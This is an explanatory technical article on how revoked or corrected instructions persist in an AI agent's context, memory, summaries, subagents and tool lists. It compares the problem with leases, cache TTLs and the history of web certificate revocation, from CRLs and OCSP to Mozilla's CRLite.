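# How Corrections and Revocations Take Effect on Instructions an AI Agent Has Already Taken In

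## Where an agent's instructions are kept and how they go out of date

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It runs a command or queries a database, reads the result, and picks the next step. People steer agents with instructions, such as a company policy, a description of how a tool works, or a note from last week. Training puts further guidance into the model itself. In each case the agent works from a copy. When the issuer (the person or organisation with the authority to give the instruction) changes or withdraws the original, the copies stay the same until a person or program updates or removes them.

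Outdated copies were a problem for engineers long before language models. Browsers hold certificates that the issuing authority has revoked, and caches serve old versions of pages that have since been rewritten. Agents add a further complication because their copy of an instruction is usually ordinary text, so what they do with an outdated one depends on how a model interprets it.

A company might have an agent that deploys software (puts new code into live use) under a rule that one reviewer may approve a deployment. If the head of engineering changes the rule to require two reviewers after a bad release, an agent still working from the old rule will deploy code with one approval, and nothing in its records will look wrong. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) build one of the test scenarios in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* on nearly the same policy change.

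### The agent, the harness and the context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a harness to run that loop. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and can stop it. In its coding agent, for example, Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven such systems and divide a harness into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of further agents, and extensions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists deciding what the model sees and where the system stores its state among the harness's jobs, and these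 two matter most for revocation.

The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the context, and sends the whole context again. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls.

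The model keeps nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the harness re-sends the core instructions, the project's instructions, every earlier message and every tool result with each request. So if the one-reviewer rule entered the context at nine in the morning, the model reads it again at every later step in the session. The rule stays active until the harness removes it or newer text outweighs it.

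Harness builders have a financial reason to avoid removing an outdated instruction. Model providers keep the computation for the opening stretch of a request and reuse it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Claude Code's users pay roughly a tenth of the normal price for reused text, but a change anywhere in the opening stretch forces the provider to recompute everything after it. Bolin reports that this is why, when the configuration changes mid-conversation, Codex appends a new message where it can instead of editing the earlier one. The correction is then at the end of the context, while the old rule is still at the beginning.

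The harness may also alter the text on its way to the model. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, writes an agent's action at step *t* as

*a<sub>t</sub>* = *M*(*E*(*H<sub>t</sub>*)),

where *H<sub>t</sub>* is the raw history, *E* is the software that selects, shortens and rewrites that history, and *M* is the model. A rule can be present in *H<sub>t</sub>* and fail to survive *E*. It may drop out entirely (eviction), come through in a looser paraphrase (semantic weakening), or keep its wording but end up attached to the wrong object (misbinding). Corrections run the same risks as the rules they correct, and possibly worse ones. If the one-reviewer rule sits in a file that the harness always includes, and someone mentioned the two-reviewer rule only in conversation, the correction is the likelier of the two to disappear.

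### Six places a copy can sit

By the time the head of engineering changes the policy, the old rule may be in any of these places, or all of them.

| Where the copy sits | Who can change it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The client's list of tools | The tool's operator changes the original; the client software replaces its copy | At the next fetch, or on a change notice |
| The context | The harness, or a person who restarts the session | At the next request, if the harness supplies the new text |
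| A compaction summary | The model writes it; people seldom edit it | At the next compaction, if the old rule does not carry over |
| A memory store | The agent, the user, or the store's own update process | When the agent next loads or retrieves the record |
| Another agent | The agent that delegated the task, or whoever runs the second agent | When a message arrives, or the harness stops the second agent |
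| The model's weights | The developer who trains the model | After further training and a new release |

The tool list also contains instructions, because a tool's description can guide how the agent uses it. The deployment tool's description, for example, might include the line "call this once a reviewer has approved". Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for discovering and calling outside tools. The client, which is the part of the harness that connects to the tool's server, keeps the list it last fetched. Under the protocol's *Caching* (2026), the server attaches a time to live (TTL), the period for which the client may use its copy before fetching again, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The TTL is only a hint, since the server may change its tools sooner. It can then send an invalidation message, a notice to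 stop using the copy. If the network is down when the client tries to refetch, it may keep using the old list. Continuing without being able to check the current status is called soft-fail, and refusing to continue is called hard-fail.

An agent can keep following the copy of an instruction in its context after the original has changed. Claude Code reads a project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, once at the start of a session. Later edits don't reach the running agent until the user clears or compacts the conversation, or restarts Claude Code. Anthropic documents this as intended behaviour.

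Compaction replaces a long context with a summary so that the agent can continue. The model writes the summary and later reads it as its own notes, often without any person having seen it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, quotes a case from a synthetic task in which an approver allowed a renaming at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3, but the summary still reported that the approver had said yes. People can't always correct a summary by hand. According to Bolin, the summary Codex uses includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation, so a person can't find an old rule there and delete it. Compaction can also help a correction take effect, because Claude Code re-reads the main instruction file from disk afterwards. This brings the corrected file into the context, though perhaps next to a summary that still repeats the old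 rule.

A memory store holds notes outside the context so that later sessions can use them. Claude Code's notes are plain text files that the user can edit or delete at any time, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file at the start of every session. These notes stay on one machine, so if agents on ten developers' laptops have each noted that one reviewer is enough, there are ten notes to correct. Other stores use soft revocation, which marks a record as invalid but keeps it for audit. The mark does not necessarily stop an agent from receiving the record.

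Agents also hand work to other agents. A subagent in Claude Code starts its own conversation, so correcting the parent's context doesn't change the instructions the subagent was given. When the subagent finishes, it sends the parent a summary, which Anthropic says is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long. Any work the subagent did under the old instructions reaches the parent as a finished result.

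The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain no text to edit. If a developer trained the model on examples in which a single approval was enough, changing that behavior takes more training or some form of unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data.

Summaries, notes, delegated tasks and the plans an agent writes for itself are all derived copies, which are texts produced from an instruction that can outlast it.

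### Ageing, supersession, revocation and retraction

A copy of an instruction is stale when it no longer matches what its issuer currently says. Instructions can also go wrong in other ways, which need different remedies.

Some instructions go out of date without anyone revoking them. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) traces an example in pyflow, a tool for analysing program code. Pyflow's instruction file for coding agents gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The tests moved to another folder in July 2026, but the line stayed in the file through two later edits. An agent's copy would have matched the original exactly, but the original was wrong. (The paper calls this stale as well, which is a wider use of the word.) Schemes for spreading revocations don't help in such cases, because there is no revocation to spread.

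Supersession is the replacement of an instruction or fact by a newer one on the same matter, as when a rule requiring two reviewers replaces a rule requiring one. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes staleness as a relation between the remembered content and the current record, while the memory's link to its original source stays correct. Checking provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, therefore doesn't reveal that an instruction is out of date. The one-reviewer rule came from the head of engineering, so an agent that checks only its origin will find it genuine.

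Revocation is an act by the issuer that ends the authority of an instruction, permission or credential, with or without a replacement. Had the company withdrawn the one-reviewer rule without replacing it, the agent would need a default, which could be anything from "nobody may deploy" to "anyone may deploy". A superseding rule also revokes the old one, but only for a reader who can tell that both rules concern the same thing. That is easy when both rules mention reviewers, and harder when the new policy refers to "change control" and never mentions deployments.

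Retraction withdraws a statement because it was false from the start, so unlike revocation, it calls past actions into question. If a rule changes from requiring one approval to requiring two, deployments made with one approval before the change remain legitimate. But if the rule always required two, and an agent misread the policy page and saved "one reviewer suffices" to memory, every deployment that relied on that note was unauthorized, and someone has to review them all. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, uses "revocation" for a related case, in which the owner discovers that a source was malicious and all memory derived from it must become invalid.

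### Instructions and credentials

An instruction takes effect only if the model follows it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that when two of them conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Withdrawing an instruction therefore also depends on the model following the withdrawal, and the model may have both the old and new versions in its context.

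A credential is a key, password or token that another system checks before acting on a request. If the company cancels the agent's deployment token, and the deployment service checks the token's current status, the service refuses the next request whatever the model's context contains. Permissions that the harness enforces work the same way. When a user adds a rule that denies Claude Code an entire tool, Claude cannot call that tool from the next request on, even mid-turn. An edit to CLAUDE.md made at the same moment would not take effect until the session was restarted, cleared or compacted.

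A cached credential can go on granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what agents retain between tasks. Cancelling a credential can also block too much. If a new rule requires two approvals for each deployment, cancelling the agent's deployment token stops even the deployments that have them. Enforcing the rule exactly would require the deployment service to count reviewers itself. Many instructions have no credential tied to them, so a company that changes its mind about how cautiously an agent should word release notes has no token to cancel.

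### The four steps of a revocation

A revocation takes effect only if it is issued, reaches the holder of the copy, overrides the old text, and governs both the action and all derived copies. The two-reviewer rule can fail at any of these points.

A correction may never reach the agent if the head of engineering announces the change in a meeting and nobody edits the file the agent reads. The staff then follow the new policy while the agent still follows the old one. A half-finished edit is nearly as bad. If someone adds the new rule under "Releases" but leaves the old one under "Deployment", the file contains both.

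Suppose someone correctly edits an agent's instruction file at ten o'clock to revoke its permission to deploy with only one approval. The agent's session began at nine, and its context still contains the nine o'clock version of the file, so at eleven it deploys with one approval.

Even when the new rule is in the context, the model may not be able to tell that it replaces the old one. Claude Code concatenates all the instruction files it finds, and none overrides the others. Memory stores can give the model even less information. In what Shen and colleagues call the standard pattern, the application passes on only the text of each record, without its date or status. The model then has both "one reviewer suffices" and "two reviewers must approve" in its context, with nothing to show which is in force.

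The last failure, and the hardest to see, occurs when a plan still relies on a rule that has been replaced. When asked how many reviewers a deployment needs, the agent correctly answers two. But the plan it wrote at half past nine, based on the old rule, still has the entry "change approved, deploy at noon". The entry doesn't mention reviewers, so a search for the old wording would miss it. Ding and colleagues state the general requirement that a record may influence an action only under a current, unrevoked authority. Meeting this requirement for a plan requires knowing which rule the plan came from. *ClawMMU* approaches this by attaching to each piece of derived memory a list of everything that went into it.

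The exposure window is the time between a revocation and the last moment at which someone can still act on an old copy. If the revocation happens at time *t*<sub>0</sub>, and copy *i* stays usable until *t<sub>i</sub>*, the window is the largest value of *t<sub>i</sub>* − *t*<sub>0</sub> over all the copies. In the example, the tool list might refresh by five past ten and the session might end at six in the evening. Unless it has an expiry date, the note on a developer's laptop loads again every morning until somebody corrects or deletes it.

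## Giving instructions an expiry date

The note on a developer's laptop persists because nothing ends it. Engineers often avoid this problem by granting authority for a limited time and making the holder renew it. A revocation message can get lost, be sent to a machine that is off, or be blocked by an attacker. These failures leave the old rule in force if authority continues by default, but they stop the agent if authority lapses by default. The issuer doesn't have to know who holds copies or reach them, as long as each holder has a working clock and software that enforces the expiry date.

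### How a lease works

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, worked out a precise version of this idea for file servers. Workstations in their system kept copies of files from a central server, and no workstation was ever to use an outdated copy, even when the network failed. A lease is a promise from the server to a workstation that lasts for a fixed period, called the term. With a term of ten seconds, it works like this:

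1. A workstation fetches a file, and the server sends a ten-second lease with it. Until the lease runs out, the workstation can read its own copy without asking the server.
2. After that, the workstation must renew the lease before it reads the file again. If the file has changed in the meantime, the server sends the new version.
3. When someone wants to change the file, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval. A workstation that approves stops using its copy.
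4. If a leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease has run out and then makes the change. It grants no new leases on the file while it waits.

A crashed or disconnected workstation therefore delays a change by ten seconds at most. It also can't keep using the old file, because the lease expires on the workstation as well. A server that restarts after a crash may have lost its record of which workstations hold leases, so it makes no changes until the longest lease it could have granted has expired.

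The workstation has to stop slightly early, because the lease spends some of its term in transit and the two clocks may disagree. If the server grants a term *t<sub>s</sub>*, the workstation can use

*t<sub>c</sub>* = max(0, *t<sub>s</sub>* − (*m*<sub>prop</sub> + 2*m*<sub>proc</sub>) − *ε*),

where *m*<sub>prop</sub> is the time a message takes to travel, *m*<sub>proc</sub> is the time a machine takes to send or receive it, and *ε* is the allowance for clock error. A ten-second lease that takes a tenth of a second to arrive, with a half-second allowance, leaves 9.4 seconds. A workstation clock that runs fast only causes unnecessary renewals. A slow one is dangerous, because the workstation may still trust its copy after the server has changed the file.

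Unlike a lease, a TTL does not constrain the issuer. Gray and Cheriton's example of a TTL is the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. A name server sets how long others may keep its answer, but it can change the record before that time is up. Everyone with the old answer keeps using it until it expires.

Suppose the head of engineering submits the two-reviewer rule at ten o'clock, and the policy server can't reach one agent, whose copy of the old rule expires at 10:40. Under a lease, the new rule takes effect at 10:40. Until then one approval is the official requirement, so no copy is stale. Under a TTL, the new rule is official at ten, and the unreachable agent may break it for forty minutes. The agent might make the same deployments in both cases, but with the lease it is certain which rule governed each one, which matters to an auditor. A manager reacting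 to a bad release, however, won't want to wait for the slowest agent and would probably prefer the TTL. Recent papers on agents mostly use "lease" loosely, for any authority that lapses unless the holder renews it.

### The price of a short lifetime

If a copy has a lifetime *L* and the revocation comes at a random moment, the time left on the copy is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*. The mean exposure is *L*/2 and the maximum is *L*. A group's exposure window lasts until the last copy expires, so the mean understates it for a large group of agents. If *n* agents fetched their copies at unrelated times, the expected window is *Ln*/(*n* + 1). For 10,000 agents and a one-hour lifetime, that is within half a second of the full hour.

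Halving the lifetime halves the exposure but doubles the number of fetches. With a one-hour lifetime, 10,000 agents make 240,000 fetches a day. With a one-minute lifetime, they make 14.4 million, or about 167 a second.

Gray and Cheriton found that this cost can be small when machines read files often and rarely change them. In their measurements, a ten-second term cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of what checking before every read would have required. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. For system files that every workstation used, they proposed that the server broadcast one renewal for a whole directory at regular intervals. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the broadcast and waits for the existing leases to run out. A company's policies also have many readers and few changes. In *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven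 Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, Yin, Alvisi and colleagues also grouped leases, which cut the messages at servers by 40% in a simulation based on web traffic.

Agents also act much faster than people, so they can do a lot under a revoked instruction in even a minute. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures exposure as the agent's speed multiplied by the TTL. In its simulation, an agent that made 100 calls per unit of time and held a 60-unit permission made 6,000 calls after the revocation. When the agent had to renew its permission after every 50 calls, it made 50. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) likewise limits an agent's lease by a number of protected actions. An agent that must fetch the approval rule again after every five deployments can make at most five under the old rule, however fast it works. But if it deploys only once a month, it could follow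 the old rule for nearly half a year, so a cautious design would limit both actions and time.

### Shorter web certificates

The web is now testing expiry on a very large scale. A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. A certificate authority issues it, and the visitor's browser checks it. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but revocations don't reliably reach browsers, whether through published lists or a status service. The industry has therefore decided to make certificates expire sooner.

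In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate authorities and all four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted in favour, and five authorities abstained. According to the timetable Helme gives, the limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

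The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives two reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes that also apply to instructions. A certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely those facts are to have changed. Revocation also needs several parties to act, and some don't. Authorities don't always revoke certificates by the required deadline. The ballot describes expiry dates, and browsers' enforcement of them, as "incredibly reliable" by comparison.

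Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, has gone further by offering certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin (2026), announcing them in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, argued that because revocation is unreliable, a stolen key can otherwise stay useful for up to 90 days. By the arithmetic above, the change cuts the mean exposure from 45 days to 80 hours. The short certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* reported in July 2026 that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days. The default lifetime will drop to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 in 2028. We have therefore learned more from the trial so far about what operators need to change than about how much harm shorter lifetimes prevent.

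Operators mainly worry that a missed renewal will take their site down. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained, called the final step to 47 days too drastic. It warned, in a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, that sites unable to automate their renewals might give up encrypted connections. Automation can fail as well. In *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026), Let's Encrypt asks operators to search their scripts for fixed renewal dates and to renew at about two thirds of the certificate's lifetime. A script that renews every 60 days works with a 90-day certificate but would leave a 45-day certificate expired for 15 days.

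Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, supports short lifetimes but calculates that they leave little time to fix a failed renewal. An operator who renews a 47-day certificate on day 30 has about two weeks to fix a failure. One who renews a seven-day certificate on day four has three days, or roughly one if the failure falls on a weekend. Ristić expects the coming generation of quantum-resistant certificates to have a seven-day limit, since Apple has said it will impose one.

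The issuer can fail too. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that it stopped issuing certificates for a time on 8 May 2026 after finding that some of its own certificates broke an industry rule. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations due to Lets Encrypt Outage* (2026) records about two and a half hours of disruption to the company's cloud database service. A website with a month left on its certificate could ignore a stoppage like that, but an agent whose rules last one minute, and which starts renewing them after 40 seconds, has only 20 seconds to get new ones before they expire. For agents, this dependence on the issuer is probably a bigger drawback of short lifetimes than the extra traffic.

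A certificate authority can renew a certificate without rechecking the facts behind it. After Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain name, it currently reuses the result for up to 30 days. If the name changes hands just after the check, the old owner could obtain a 90-day certificate on day 30, valid until day 120. In 2028 the reuse period will shrink to seven hours. Refetching an agent's instructions likewise doesn't check whether they are still correct. Pyflow's outdated test command would have survived any number of refetches because the original file was wrong. An expiry date catches this kind of error only if it applies to the original, so that an instruction lapses unless its owner confirms that it is still correct.

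### Expiry on an agent's copies

A browser checks a certificate's expiry date against the clock and refuses the certificate if it has expired, but a language model can't be relied on to do the same with expiry dates in its context. The time-to-live (TTL) on an MCP tool list, set in the ttlMs field, applies only to the client's copy. An old tool description already in the context stays there until the harness replaces it, so even with a five-minute TTL, the model can remain exposed to it for the whole session.

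To enforce the lifetime, the harness has to store an expiry time for each piece of text it puts into the context. Before every request, it would check those times and drop or refresh any expired text. Changes near the start of the context would also lose the discount on reused text. Writing "valid until 5 p.m." into the instruction is cheaper, but it works only if the model knows the time and acts on it.

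Removing an expired instruction can be worse than leaving it in the context. When a certificate or deployment token expires, its holder loses the ability to do something, which is usually safe. But "One reviewer must approve" is a restriction, and if it disappears without a replacement, the agent may deploy with no approval. An expired restriction needs a substitute, such as an instruction not to deploy until the harness has fetched the current rule. The harness would also have to hard-fail, meaning that it blocks deployments itself if the fetch fails. A client that soft-fails keeps using its old copy after the expiry date, so an attacker who can block the network can keep the old rule in effect indefinitely.

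Expiry is easier to enforce on credentials, and most recent designs for agents put it there. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, ties a subagent's credential to regular signals from its parent. According to Ding and colleagues, once the parent stops, the subagent's authority ends within a provable time limit. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity, a subagent's token typically lasts minutes, and verification fails if anyone extends its lifetime while passing it on. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), a design for agents on supercomputers, handles the clock problem much as Gray and Cheriton did. Each machine counts its lease from when it sent its request and subtracts a safety margin, so a slow network can only shorten the lease.

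Products in everyday use are often less strict about when an approval expires. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, studied eight production coding agents and found that a user's approval can carry over into later tasks and sessions.

An expired credential also doesn't stop what the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that the agent may have used a token to create another token, or to launch a job that keeps running after the first token expires. For example, an agent could schedule a deployment for noon using a token that expires at 10 a.m. If the scheduler doesn't check the agent's authority again before deploying, the code goes live two hours after that authority ended.

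GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, deletes a stored fact after 28 days without use. GitHub (2026) says the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates the fact and uses it. To validate a fact, the agent looks up the lines of code that the memory cites. If they contradict the memory, GitHub says, the system encourages the agent to store a corrected version. This works much like a lease, except that the model approves the renewal without the issuer. The check makes sense for facts about code, because the agent can compare them with the current code. But a reviewer rule may exist only in a policy document outside the repository, and the deployment script that the memory cites might not change when the rule does. If the agent deploys every day, the old note could pass its check each time and never expire.

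## Publishing revocations: the record of web certificates

If a rule is withdrawn before its expiry date, copies of it stay usable until that date. Issuers could instead publish what they have revoked, and anyone relying on a copy could check before using it. Certificate authorities and browser makers have tried to make this work for web certificates for more than 25 years. They now do it for hundreds of millions of certificates, but for most of that time the checks did little to stop attackers.

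A web certificate ties a key to a site's name and carries a serial number. Anyone who steals the site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, so the owner asks the authority that issued the certificate to revoke it. Authorities also revoke certificates issued by mistake, and many revocations are administrative, because the owner has replaced one certificate with another. Deleting the authority's own copy would achieve little, since the site's server has a copy and the thief may have one too. Revocation is permanent, according to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), a critical overview from the Asia-Pacific internet registry. To restore trust in a site, an authority has to issue a new certificate with a new serial number.

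### Revocation lists and status queries

The oldest mechanism is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which an authority lists the serial number of each unexpired certificate it has revoked. The file also shows when the authority issued it and when the next one is due. A browser downloads the list, checks the signature and looks for the serial number of the website's certificate. One Let's Encrypt list that APNIC examined had 1,562 entries and was valid from 22 April to 1 May 2026. A browser that downloaded it on the first day could keep using it for nine days and miss any revocation made in that time.

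Downloading a whole list doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting, but it can take a long time. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) reports that, across 2,800 lists, an entry took up 38 bytes on average. Half the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but most certificates belonged to longer ones, so the list for the median certificate was 51 kB. The largest list was 76 MB. To check a certificate properly, a browser had to finish downloading the list before it could load the page. In 2014 a software flaw called Heartbleed exposed many sites' private keys to theft, and the revocations that followed added an estimated $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill for serving its lists, according to Schanck's *Clubcards for the WebPKI*.

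The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), standardised in 1999, lets a browser check the status of a single certificate. The browser sends the serial number, and the authority returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange is usually under a kilobyte. The status can be out of date, because authorities prepare responses in advance and browsers can reuse them. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, surveyed several popular authorities and found that their responses were valid for about seven days. A "good" status also means only that the authority has not revoked a certificate with that number, and it may never have issued one.

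Each query reveals to the authority the user's network address and the site they are about to visit. Browsers usually sent these queries unencrypted, so anyone watching the connection could also read them. The queries also slowed browsing. Google engineer Adam Langley's post *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) put the median time for a successful query at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second.

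### When the check gets no answer

For ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Langley tested what browsers did when they couldn't reach the certificate authority. He placed a small program between the browser and the network that let encrypted connections to websites through and returned an error for everything else, including every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 loaded the test site with no indication of a problem. The only change in Firefox 3.6 was that it dropped the marking for sites whose owners had passed stricter identity checks. Chrome showed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore. It refused to connect to sites that required browsers to use encryption, but Langley later removed that behaviour.

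The browsers were soft-failing, meaning that they accepted a certificate when the status query got no answer. This defeats the purpose of the check when someone is attacking the connection, and Langley compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen certificate, an attacker has to intercept the user's traffic, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point. The attacker can then usually block the status query too, so the browser accepts the revoked certificate.

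Refusing the connection instead (hard-fail) would close this gap. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explains why browser makers avoided it. Hotel Wi-Fi often requires guests to log in on an encrypted page while blocking the status servers, so under hard-fail they couldn't log in. A fault at one authority could also make many of the sites it serves unreachable, which would give attackers a reason to cause such faults.

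Liu and colleagues nevertheless favoured hard-fail. They argued that it would show users the risk they were taking and lead customers to put pressure on authorities with unreliable status servers. They also thought the danger of outages was overstated, because status responses are small files that many servers can store and deliver. Internet Explorer 11 already refused a site's certificate when it couldn't obtain the status, so at least one major browser maker considered the outages tolerable. But according to Ristić, the authorities had invested little in status servers while few browsers were sending queries, and when traffic grew, the servers were often slow.

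The security site GRC defended soft-fail in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, arguing that not every attacker can block the revocation check. For instance, someone who has hijacked a site's traffic near its server may have no control over the user's connection to the authority. Langley replied that an attacker who controls the site can pass an authority's ownership checks and get a new certificate, and can go to another authority whenever the owner has a certificate revoked. He accepted that soft-fail helps with signed programs. An attacker who emails someone a malicious program doesn't need to control the recipient's network, so blocking the check takes a second, much harder attack.

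### Stapling

With stapling, the website's server fetches the status response for its own certificate and attaches it to each new connection. The browser gets the same signed response without sending a query, which removes the delay and the privacy leak. But the response can still be several days old, so a thief with a stolen certificate can save a "good" response from before the revocation and attach it until it expires. The thief can also attach nothing, in which case the browser falls back on a query that the thief can block.

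Must-Staple was meant to stop a thief from leaving out the stapled response. If a certificate carries the Must-Staple mark, browsers should refuse the connection unless the server also sends a current response. Site owners could therefore choose hard-fail for their own sites. Firefox supported Must-Staple, but Chrome and Safari did not. Popular web servers also handled stapling so poorly that a site using Must-Staple risked going offline, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. Ordinary stapling was also rare. In a March 2015 scan, Liu and colleagues found that only 3% of certificates were served only by servers that supported it.

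The same study tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system against 244 certificate set-ups. With default settings, no browser both checked every certificate and refused to connect whenever a status was missing. No mobile browser checked whether certificates had been revoked. Two Android browsers requested a stapled response but connected even when the status was "revoked", so a revocation could reach the device and still have no effect.

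Site owners didn't always revoke certificates when they should have, either. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, a month after Heartbleed was announced, only about 13% of the owners who needed to revoke their certificates had done so. They describe a stalemate in which owners saw little point in revoking because browsers rarely checked for revocations, and browser makers had little reason to add checks when so few owners revoked.

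### Chrome's selected list

Google turned off most live checks in Chrome in 2012 and began sending the browser a short list of revoked certificates, the CRLSet, through its update system. Checking the list requires no network request, so it causes no delay and reveals nothing about the user's browsing. If an update doesn't arrive, Chrome keeps using the old list. To exploit this, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of the revocation, whereas defeating a live check only requires blocking the network during the attack.

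The list was small because Google left most revocations out. Liu and colleagues found 11.5 million revocations in the authorities' own lists, and only 0.35% of them ever appeared in a CRLSet. Those that did usually appeared within two days. Chromium's *CRLSets* says the list is mainly for blocking certificates quickly in emergencies. Google does not publish how it chooses the entries.

Google had hoped to include the important revocations and leave out the administrative ones, but certificate authorities mostly didn't label them well enough. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), about half of all revocations still have no stated reason, and owners may not want to admit that someone stole their key.

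A complete list of revocations looked too big to distribute. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley did a quick search of the published lists, found 4.2 million revocations, and calculated that they would take up 39 MB in Chrome's format. Langley expected the list to reach about 300 MB within five years. Every user would have to download it and keep it up to date, and Langley doubted that revocation was worth it.

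### How CRLite fits every revocation into a few megabytes

Researchers proposed CRLite in 2017 to send browsers every revocation in compressed form. It depends on public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. From these logs and the authorities' revocation lists, Mozilla can work out which certificates exist and which are revoked. It then needs to encode only a yes or no for each known certificate, not its serial number.

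Schanck, who works at Mozilla, describes the current encoding, which has two stages:

1. A filter picks out every revoked certificate, but also picks out a small share of the others by mistake. This share is about 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>, where Mozilla chooses *k*.
2. Mozilla runs every known certificate through the filter to find its mistakes. A second table then stores roughly one bit for each certificate the filter picked out, which separates the revoked ones from the mistakes.

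For *n* certificates, of which *r* are revoked, the size in bits is about

(1 + *ε*)(*rk* + *r* + (*n* − *r*)/2<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *ε* is a small overhead of about 0.02. On 31 October 2024 there were 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones, for which the best *k* is 6. The filter would pick out all the revoked certificates and about 14 million others, and the two stages together would need about 9.5 MB. Storing one bit for every certificate would take 113 MB.

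Schanck reduces the size further by encoding each authority's certificates separately. Some authorities revoke far more often than others, and a group with no revocations takes up almost no space. By November 2024 this method stored the status of over 900 million valid and 8 million revoked certificates in 6.7 MB. That is less than seven bits for each revoked certificate, compared with about 300 bits for an entry in an ordinary list.

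Between full downloads, the browser fetches small updates that contain only new revocations. Six-hour updates averaged 26.8 kB when compressed. Schanck calculated how the total download changes with the time between updates:

| Time between updates | Time between full downloads | Average download per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 days | 493 kB |
| 12 hours | 45 days | 279 kB |
| 24 hours | 90 days | 193 kB |
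| 48 hours | 180 days | 150 kB |

The updates total about 107 kB a day in every row. Updating less often saves bandwidth only because the browser can go longer between full downloads without searching through more update files.

The encoding gives correct results only for certificates that Mozilla knew about when it built the filter, so each file also records which parts of the logs it covers, and the browser checks this first. In Firefox's test version, CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% involved certificates outside its coverage. Schanck thinks most of these were very new or came from private authorities. The remaining 2% came from users who hadn't downloaded the files. In these cases the browser fell back on the older methods.

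A mass revocation could make the files much larger. Schanck considers an authority with 180 million certificates that normally revokes one in a thousand and adds about 0.29 MB to the download. If it revoked half of them at random, its share would grow to 25.4 MB. If it instead revoked every certificate issued in a particular week, grouping certificates by expiry date as well as by authority would keep its share at about 0.27 MB. A revocation that follows a simple rule, such as "everything issued that week", takes little data to describe however many certificates it covers.

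### Firefox adopts CRLite and Let's Encrypt closes OCSP

Mozilla's first version of CRLite, which it began testing in 2020, was too large to give to all users. The smaller encoding made a full release possible. Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* dated that release to 1 April 2025, with Firefox 137 on desktop. Mozilla set updates to every 12 hours, and users download about 300 kB a day on average. As CRLite's share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up an encrypted connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla then scheduled live queries for ordinary certificates to end in Firefox 142. Schanck's bug report *Enable CRLite on mobile* records CRLite's extension to Android in version 145.

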